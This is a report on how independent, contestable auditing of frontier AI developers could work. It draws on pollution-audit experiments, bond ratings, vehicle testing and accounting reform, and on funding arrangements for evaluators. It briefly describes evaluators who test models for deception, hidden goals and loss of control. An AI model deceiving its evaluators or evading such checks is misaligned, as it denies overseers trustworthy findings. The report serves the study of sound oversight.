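# Independent and contestable AI auditing: the institutions it needs

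## What makes an AI evaluation independent, and what makes it contestable?

AI auditing means checking the claims AI companies make about their systems, especially the claim that a system is safe enough to train, use or sell. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their own models before release. Nonprofit research groups, government institutes, consulting firms and academics also test them, sometimes without the company's invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

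The case for outside evaluation is that a developer knows more about its model than anyone else and gains from a favourable result. It knows how it trained the model, how often the model misbehaved in internal use, and which tests it ran but left out of the announcement. Everyone else sees only the product and a document the developer wrote. A favourable result lets the developer sell the model, while an unfavourable one causes delay and may let a rival catch up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this conflict of interest puts pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier companies also largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who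 pays, what the public may read and how to interpret the results.

A developer's safety claim alone gives a reader little reason to trust the developer, even though the claim may well be true, because a careless firm can make much the same claim as a careful one with less effort.

### Evaluation, audit and the three parties

An evaluation assesses what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how risky it is. An audit is a structured check of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported judgement. Running a model through 200 hacking exercises and counting its successes is an evaluation. Checking whether the company followed its published safety policy before releasing the model, and reporting yes or no with reasons, is an audit. An audit often includes evaluations, but it also needs a standard, because the auditor can't find a breach without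 one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes a standard in its definition, along with independence and evidence.

The terms for who does the checking come from product certification. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the checker is outside the developer and is not its customer. Verma and colleagues express the common view that internal audits help a firm improve its product, but that outsiders do not regard them as independent and rarely see the results.

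A "third-party" evaluator is outside the developer, but the label guarantees very little about how freely it can work. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment mainly as a way to confirm a developer's own evaluations and claims, "where appropriate", though it also mentions independence of method as a benefit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and criteria themselves, and to examine the whole company as well as single models. An evaluator who may only repeat the developer's test can catch an arithmetical error but cannot show that the test was the wrong one.

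Seven organisations come up again and again in this field.

- METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour, including the hidden pursuit of goals that nobody gave them.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that develops methods for examining how AI systems behave.
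- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that wants third-party auditing of frontier AI to become "effective and universal", in the words of its co-founder, Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*.
- The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of evaluators with a voluntary standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before their release.
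- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the Department of Commerce.

Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members work on shared approaches to measuring advanced AI, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found safety problems in pre-release tests and that developers then fixed them. This is some of the better evidence that outside testing helps. Some of the people writing this literature have a professional interest in more auditing, though. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has authors at AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

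### Independence

An AI evaluation is independent when the evaluator can choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the party being assessed or from whoever provides money or access. Independence can be financial, operational or editorial, and an evaluator can have one kind without the others.

An evaluator is financially independent if its income doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Fees are the most obvious source of dependence, but free computing credits and the hope of another contract can also create it. Older auditing regimes provide evidence on how much such payments bias auditors' judgement.

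Operational independence is control over the work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and continue the work without anyone else's approval. They warn against mistaking participation for authority. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never reached more than partial independence. Time is another resource that evaluators may not control. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 puts the time that an independent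 evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more.

Editorial independence depends on who has final say over the report. A developer can fairly ask to redact specified confidential material, and Brundage and colleagues would also give it a structured chance to correct factual errors. Editorial control goes further, because it lets the developer approve, change or block what the evaluator publishes, and so soften or suppress a conclusion. A contract may rule out such control even when the evaluator is paid, and an unpaid evaluator may still be subject to it.

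Accountants also distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if her judgement is free of the client's influence. She is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew of her ties to the client would conclude that it was. The profession requires both because readers of an audit cannot inspect the auditor's state of mind and can judge only by the ties they can see. METR takes no payment from AI companies and controls its own research methods, but it has disclosed ties that could make it appear less independent. NPR reports METR's disclosures that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some of its people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. These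 ties do not show that METR shaded a finding, but disclosing them lets outsiders take them into account. Such ties would be hard to eliminate across the field. Robin Bloomfield, a veteran of nuclear safety assessment, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies already.

According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), professional codes treat independence as yes-or-no. The paper proposes grades from 0 to 3 instead. One grade covers the auditor's incentives, another the technical components that auditor and auditee share, and a third how well the evidence would withstand attempts to falsify it. The lowest of the three is the overall grade. Shared components matter because an auditor who scores a model with that same model's help may inherit its blind spots, even with no financial conflict of interest.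 Grading seems a more honest way to describe an evaluator like METR than pass or fail.

### Contestability

An evaluation is contestable if outsiders can examine it, challenge it and get a reasoned answer or a correction. All three are necessary. If a developer publishes only the word "passed", outsiders have nothing to examine. Publishing every detail is still not enough if the developer never replies to critics, because their objections then can't change its conclusion.

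The contestability of an evaluation differs from both auditability and the legal right to contest a decision. Auditability, as Verma and colleagues use the term, means that an AI system has the logs, documents and access somebody needs to check it, whereas contestability is a property of the check itself. The legal right applies to decisions about a person. Under European data protection law, someone refused a loan by a computer, with no human involved, can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A critic of an evaluation instead challenges a finding about a system, whether or not that system has ever affected them. Kalkar and colleagues are referring to contesting decisions, not evaluations, when they list the contestability of consequential decisions among the criteria for which systems need outside verification.

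*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out what answering a critic requires, although its subject is communities of AI agents that do science and review one another's work. It says that reviewers should record their decisions with reasons, and that a separate body should hear appeals and have the power to overturn those decisions. It adds that appeals reproduce the original bias unless they are independent too. So whoever judges a complaint about an evaluator should not owe the evaluator anything.

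### Why criticism needs institutions

Choosing evaluators of good character is probably no substitute for this machinery. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic reason in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms of science: universalism, common ownership of findings, disinterestedness and organised scepticism, which means suspending judgement and testing beliefs by evidence and logic. Fraud seemed to him remarkably rare in science, but he saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He thought the better explanation was that fellow experts scrutinise their work and can check their results, which makes honesty prudent for people with all sorts of motives. Universalism also requires every claim to face "preestablished impersonal criteria", whoever makes it. The counterpart in AI is impartial administration, which means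 running and scoring tests by the same published rules for every developer.

Merton also noticed that this arrangement, in which scientists mostly answer to other scientists, fails in some settings. Experts are more tempted to abuse their authority when they deal with lay people who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one, and qualified colleagues have less control over them. The ministers, customers and journalists who read AI evaluations are mostly lay people in this sense.

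His confidence in scrutiny now looks too high even for science. Researchers seldom try to repeat one another's experiments, and refuted results linger in the literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025). By its count, twelve years passed before Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism were debunked. Hillmert, in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, likewise finds that scholars increasingly recognise Merton's principles but have not fully put them into practice. Making a result checkable therefore makes it safer only if somebody does check it and others listen.

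The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that data never settle a hypothesis alone, because the two describe different things and background assumptions have to connect them. Suppose that a model completes 12 of 40 simulated break-ins, and an evaluator wants to know whether this supports the hypothesis that the model could not help a criminal get into a hospital's network. The evaluator must assume that the simulations resemble the hospital and that the testers tried as hard as the criminal would. An honest evaluator can hold such assumptions without noticing them, and people who do not share them are the most likely to notice. Longino therefore sets four conditions that a community must meet for its agreement to count as knowledge.

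Longino requires recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions. She also requires uptake, meaning that beliefs change over time in response to criticism; tolerating dissent is not enough. Critics must have public standards to appeal to, and those standards must themselves be open to criticism. Her fourth condition is equality of intellectual authority, which her later work calls "tempered" equality. No one may use money or political power to shut out a relevant perspective, though a participant who refuses to engage with criticism can lose standing. This condition is the most disputed. Longino describes it as a duty of inclusion, which does not require giving everyone's opinion equal weight on every technical matter. Rolin (2021) quotes her view that effective criticism needs a diversity of perspectives.

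An evaluator that takes nothing from the developer and publishes what it likes is free of the wish to please, but its tasks may still be poor or its testing half-hearted. If it keeps its tasks, records and scoring rules to itself, the public has to take its word instead of the developer's. Organised critics (researchers, civil-society groups, journalists, rival evaluators and insiders with the standing to object) can find such faults. They need the tests to be administered impartially, because if each developer's model faces a different test, no critic can tell whether a gap between two scores comes from the models or from the testing. Impartial administration depends on norms that developers share, since otherwise the company that grants the least access may appear safest. Somebody independent must also be able to report breaches of those norms.

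### One safety claim, taken apart

An invented case shows what a critic can challenge in an evaluation. Under its safety policy, a developer called Larkfield must add safeguards before releasing a new model if the model reaches a danger threshold, which is completing at least half of a set of simulated break-ins to company networks. The model completes 12 out of 40, and Larkfield announces that, at 30 per cent, the model is below the threshold. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 18 to 45 per cent, which is also below the threshold. But that interval reflects only chance variation across the 40 tasks, and Larkfield's claim also rests on six choices.

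Larkfield had to choose which version of the model to test, and it chose one from three weeks before launch. It had already trained that version to refuse harmful requests, and it counted each refusal as a failure to complete the task. A criminal who got around the refusals would therefore have a more capable tool than the score suggests. Employees and embedded evaluators could object to this immediately, but others could object only if the report identified the version. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to state the version tested and list what the evaluator left out. They also want findings reviewed when the model is updated.

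The tasks came from hacking competitions, whose puzzles are short and tidy. People who defend real networks can best judge how little these resemble an intruder's work, provided they can see the tasks. Publishing the tasks makes the evaluation easier to contest, but they can then end up in training data, and the next model may score well from memory. Larkfield could instead show them to a rival evaluator in confidence, which protects the test but moves the argument out of the public venue that Longino asks for.

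Testers also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Larkfield allowed one attempt per task. If every task carried the same 30 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, three attempts would give an expected success rate of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, well over the threshold. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true rise would be smaller, but testers would have to run the extra attempts to learn how much smaller. A rival evaluator with its own access and computing budget can challenge this choice most directly by getting a higher score. A lower score would prove little, since the rival may have tried less hard. Evaluators have not settled how much of a limited budget should go on elicitation, judging by UK AISI's published notes of a discussion.

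Larkfield counted only complete break-ins as successes. In ten other runs, the model stopped one step short. Giving each of those runs half a point would make the result 42.5 per cent, and a full point would make it 55 per cent. Anyone who can read the run records can dispute this scoring choice without access to the model. If Larkfield used its own model to score the runs, critics could also object that models tend to score their own outputs more highly.

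Larkfield's report included the 30 per cent figure but omitted the single attempt and the ten near misses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Academics and journalists can point out that the number of attempts is missing, but only someone who was present at the test and is free to publish can supply it.

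The final decision, to release without further safeguards, depends on a threshold of half the tasks, a number that no experiment yields. How much evidence one should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem philosophers of science call inductive risk. Regulators, customers and the people who would be harmed are entitled to argue about that, and Kalkar and colleagues hold that verification bodies should not decide by themselves which risks call for regulation. A hospital could argue for a threshold of a quarter of the tasks without having access to the model, and under that threshold the same 12 successes would have required Larkfield to add the safeguards.

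## What happens when auditors are chosen and paid by those they audit?

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a problem may not be hired again. The best evidence on how much this distorts audit reports comes from fields unrelated to AI.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator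 could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anybody checked the readings. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants that the researchers found eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers drew lots. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants came under a reformed system and 240 stayed under the old one. The reform had four parts:

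- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

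Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, only 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, since a plant that passes by a wide margin may attract more attention.

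The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group still placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings.

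About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for plants at up to one and a half times the limit.

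The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. Accuracy pay may have contributed, because reported pollution jumped only in the reformed group at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, but this part of the comparison was not randomized. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

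### Does it matter who pays, or who chooses?

The Gujarat reform took both the payment and the choice of auditor away from the plant. In bond rating, where agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, the source of payment changed. In the early 1970s, Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings, while Moody's had begun charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. In July 1974, Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings. Afterwards the gap disappeared because Standard & Poor's had become more generous. Its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.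 The increase appeared only for bonds whose issuers probably paid high fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that ratings from agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those from agencies paid by investors, and takes the higher ratings as a sign of better information. This is a serious objection to treating the whole rise as bias, but it doesn't explain why ratings rose only for the bonds with the strongest conflicts of interest. Both effects could be real if issuers who pay an agency give it more information and also get more lenient ratings. On this evidence, issuer payment probably inflated some ratings but did far less damage than was found in Gujarat.

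Vehicle testing in Chile more cleanly separates the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Chilean drivers must pay for an emissions test, but in many towns only one firm offers it. Prices are fixed in advance, the tests follow a standard procedure, and stations may not repair cars or advertise, so an easy pass is one of the few ways a station can attract drivers. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied 13 local markets in which the government let in another firm. Using over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, it compared the same cars at the same stations before and after the new firm arrived. At the existing stations, the pass rate on the emissions test rose by about 5 percentage points, from 90 per cent, which means they turned away only about half as many polluting cars as before.

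Most of the increase in pass rates came when a town went from one firm to two, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies in California and New York found that an extra competitor raised pass rates by less than 2 points: drivers there already had many stations to choose from. Their study is a working paper, and its estimates are smaller and noisier without an adjustment for each station's own trend. Still, drivers paid the station both before and after a competitor arrived, and the change was that they could now go elsewhere. This suggests that having someone else pay the auditor would leave much of the problem in place if the audited company still chose the auditor. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, arguing that plants would have kept looking for lenient auditors if a central pool had paid the auditors but plants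 had still chosen them.

### Why the next contract matters

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the standard explanation in *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). A first audit is expensive because the auditor has to learn the client's business and books, and changing auditors is costly for the client too. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than each later audit costs her, and can expect that profit for as long as the client keeps her. Rivals may even bid below cost for a first contract to get it. DeAngelo argued that the danger to the auditor's independence comes from this future profit, which the client can still take away, and that the low first bid does no harm in itself because that money is gone whatever the auditor later reports.

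Suppose an auditor earns 300,000 a year above her costs from one client and expects to keep the client for five more years. Ignoring interest, her future profit is 1.5 million. She then finds a serious fault. If she reports it, the client will dismiss her. If she plays it down, she keeps the 1.5 million, but she will lose 5 million in fines, damages and business from other clients if anyone exposes the report. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 0.5 million, so she is 1 million better off playing the fault down. At 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 2 million, so she is better off reporting it. The two options are equal at 30 per cent (1.5 ÷ 5), and she gains by playing the fault down if exposure is less likely than that.

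More generally, a soft report pays when *qR* is greater than *pL*. Here *q* is the chance that an adverse report costs her the client, *R* is the future profit from that client, *p* is the chance that someone exposes a soft report, and *L* is what exposure would cost her. In the example *q* is 1. Reforms work on different terms:

| Reform | Term it changes | Chance of exposure above which honesty pays |
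|---|---|---|
| No reform | None | 30% |
| An outside body assigns the auditor for a fixed term | *q* falls from 1 to 0 | 0% |
| The auditor must leave after two more years | *R* falls to 0.6 million | 12% |
| A ban on consulting for audit clients removes a third of her profit | *R* falls to 1 million | 20% |
| Regulators double the penalty | *L* rises to 10 million | 15% |
| Checkers repeat a fifth of audits and always catch a soft report | *p* rises to at least 20% | Still 30% |

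The repeat checks in the last row would not deter this auditor by themselves, because 20 per cent is below 30, but they would if combined with the two-year limit. The Gujarat reform also combined measures. Random assignment lowered *q* and repeat checks raised *p*. Accuracy pay added a little to *L*, since an auditor whose readings were wrong lost her bonus. The flat fee from the central pool stopped the plant from paying less for an unfavourable report. Bribery is still possible, but a bribe has to be larger when exposure is more likely.

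Penalties also have a practical limit. Chilean officials visit vehicle testing stations unannounced every week and can end a firm's concession, yet Barahona and colleagues report that the ministry ended only three concessions in ten years for certifying vehicles without inspecting them. They doubt that the government could credibly threaten anything harsher.

In another 1981 paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo argued that large auditors have more reason to be honest. An auditor with hundreds of clients risks losing many of them if one lenient report is discovered, so her *L* is large, while an auditor who depends on a single client has little else to lose.

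All these calculations assume that the auditor knows her report is soft. Max Bazerman and colleagues disputed this in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) and *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). As Duflo and colleagues summarise the argument, auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Such an auditor interprets doubtful entries in the client's favour and believes her interpretation. She never weighs 1.5 million against 5 million, because she thinks there is nothing to expose. Raising the penalty would therefore do little. It would help more to remove her reason for preferring one answer, by lowering *q* or *R*, or to have someone without that reason examine the same evidence.

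The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of this view, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully once their incentives changed. They do not refute it, because the reform made auditors less dependent on the plants as well as raising the risk of exposure, and because inventing a chimney reading is deliberate. Bazerman's argument applies much better to work that requires judgement than to reading a gauge.

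### Enron and the American reforms

Accounting had its own major failure in 2001, when the American energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen was also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees, and that it ignored signs of fraud. Andersen collapsed the following year.

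DeAngelo's reasoning about size implies that Andersen should have been among the safest auditors, because it had many other clients to lose, yet it lost them. One likely explanation is that a partner's interests can differ from the firm's. *R* matters much more to a partner whose career depends on one account than it does to the firm. Duflo and colleagues think that a market with a few large auditors gives better incentives than one with many small ones, but they read recent American history as showing that this isn't enough without a regulator.

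Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors on its board. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified that companies should have to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require this.

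In the model's terms, the act lowered *R* and raised *p* and *L*. It did much less about *q*, because the audited company still selects and pays the auditor. Eleven years later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Inspection still seems to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used this to compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of whom the PCAOB could inspect and some of whom it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting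 Credibility* (2020), found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspection regime began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. These measures are indirect because there is no complete record of the frauds that auditors missed.

The inspectors also keep finding a lot of poor work, even two decades after inspections began. The PCAOB's staff reported that in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower.

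### When should a public body do the audit?

A government can avoid the problem of clients choosing their auditors by doing the audit itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to see where governments do this, identifying who devises each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Eight of the regimes are American, including the certification of airliners, the approval of medical software and the audit of companies' annual reports. The ninth is the European Union's system for large online platforms.

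Public bodies did more of this work in concentrated industries and where audits were more critical. Stein and colleagues call an audit more critical if failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive or the evidence is sensitive. Cybersecurity at nuclear power plants rates high on possible harm and sensitive evidence, and medium on the other two, and public officials judge the evidence themselves. Audits of radio devices are much less critical. The devices do less harm when they fail, and they are too numerous and varied for an agency to test each one, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the agency supervises them. Audits of company accounts are also largely private, for similar reasons.

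Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues advise policymakers to ask first how critical an audit is, and then who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do it. For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks and need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle checks of company governance, most security audits and standard benchmark tests. A country with an AI industry like America's might need hundreds of public auditing staff.

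The study describes who audits what but, as it acknowledges, does not measure how well any of the nine regimes works. It assumes instead that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Some of its measures are also rough. For example, it measures public concern about an industry by the number of search results on Google News. The comparison is a useful guide to what governments have found feasible, but it can't show that public auditors reach more accurate findings than private ones.

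### Does the analogy with AI hold?

A financial auditor checks accounts against existing rules, and another accountant can check them against the same rules. The standard in Gujarat was even clearer because the pollution limit was a number. The colleges also measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods as the auditors, so the researchers had grounds to call a report false.

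AI evaluation has few standards of this kind. Koivula and Tlaie write that standards for conducting assessments and for deciding how much evidence is enough still have to be developed. In the invented Larkfield case, one attempt per task produced a success rate of 30 per cent, and three attempts might have doubled it. Both figures would be accurate, so an evaluator who hoped for more work from Larkfield could settle on one attempt and defend the choice in good faith.

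This makes the problem worse, so it is no reason to set the older evidence aside. Where no rule fixes how hard an evaluator must try, critics will struggle to show that she did not try hard enough, so *p* is low. If *p* were 5 per cent in the worked example, the penalty would have to exceed 30 million for honesty to pay. Loose standards also leave more room for the sincere but favourable readings that Bazerman and colleagues describe. While standards remain unsettled, it matters more who picks the evaluator, and penalties for bad reports are less effective. Stein and colleagues reach a similar view by another route. They would accept auditors picked by the audited company only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standardised.

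The remedies are harder to apply to AI than the diagnosis. Gujarat had around 40 audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models and few evaluators can test them, so a lottery would have few evaluators to choose from. A newly assigned evaluator would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where getting to know a client is costly, as it is in financial auditing. Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI than for factories. A second auditor can't measure the same smoke again, but a developer that keeps the tested version of a model can let a second evaluator run exactly the same tasks on it.

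Changing who pays would not remove all of *R* either. An evaluator who takes no fee may still want access to the next model before its release, and a developer can withhold that access as easily as money.

Accurate reports led the dirtiest Gujarat plants to cut their pollution because the regulator could order the electricity company to disconnect them and had a record of doing so. An honest report on an AI model will have a comparable effect only if someone who reads it has the power to act against the developer and is known to use it.

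## Who should choose and pay the evaluators of AI companies?

AI evaluators get most of their money from donations and from fees paid by the companies they evaluate, according to Brundage and colleagues. Other funding arrangements would each give a different party the power to select the evaluator and to stop the work. These powers may matter as much as who pays. In Chile, for example, drivers had always paid for their own vehicle tests, but stations passed more cars once drivers could go to another station.

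| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who can end the work | Whom the evaluator comes to depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Donors | The evaluator proposes and the developer agrees | Donors, by not renewing a grant | Donors |
| Several developers, through a pool | The managers of the pool | The managers, or developers who stop contributing | Whoever governs the pool |
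| Government | Officials | Ministers or legislators, through the budget | The government of the day |
| The developer, as the client of a licensed verifier | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer, by switching, or the licensing body | Clients and the licensing body |

In every row, the developer can also stop the evaluation by refusing access, unless a law or binding contract gives the evaluator a right to it.

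### The developer as client

The largest example of direct payment began on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. The team, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will try to make models misbehave to expose flaws (red-teaming), assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

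Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company cited the urgency of the work and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed this in June, in a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree about where the money should eventually come from, but disagree about whether a company should pay its evaluator until then.

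Accenture also has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, a programming tool, and the companies would launch a joint offering to corporate clients. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code. Faculty recently became part of Accenture, which agreed to buy it in January 2026, when it had about 400 staff. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reports that Faculty's chief executive would become chief technology officer of Accenture as a whole.

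After a damaging report, Anthropic might therefore not renew Accenture's evaluation contract, and Accenture's own clients might hesitate to buy services built on Claude. Clients might hesitate even if Anthropic welcomed the criticism. Anthropic presents Accenture's business of selling these services as a qualification, because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. That knowledge is probably useful for testing for ordinary failures at work, but a firm could acquire it without selling Claude.

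More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day of the announcement. They said embedded evaluators should not belong to or be governed by frontier developers, should receive no reward that depends on their findings, and should have no other significant business with the developers. On any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet the last condition.

Accenture's own billion does not make it more independent either, because it can recover that investment only if developers keep hiring it. The more it spends in advance, the more it stands to lose if a client leaves. DeAngelo had the same concern about future profits in financial auditing. The danger would be smaller if Accenture had many clients for this work and Anthropic had several evaluators, and the arrangement allows both. "Anthropic will work with other evaluators to be announced in the coming weeks,"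 the company said, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A lenient report is riskier for one evaluator when a second looks at the same evidence.

Some for-profit evaluators sell tests without also running a consultancy. Vals AI is a start-up that builds benchmarks of how well models do the work of particular industries. According to CNBC (2026), it grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. With investors' money, a young company can avoid depending on any one developer's fee. But its investors expect it to grow, and it has to find paying customers. These could include businesses that use AI models, which Brundage and colleagues list among the alternatives to payment by the developer. Such businesses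 want to know about a model's faults before they rely on it, but they have less reason to pay for a report that their competitors can read for free. Selling to them therefore suits private advice better than public findings.

### Evaluators that live on donations

METR, which takes no money from AI companies, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because commitments include money that donors may not yet have paid. In October 2024, donors brought together by the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint programme of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that about $17 million of this was for METR, which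 is more than the total contributions METR reported for that year.

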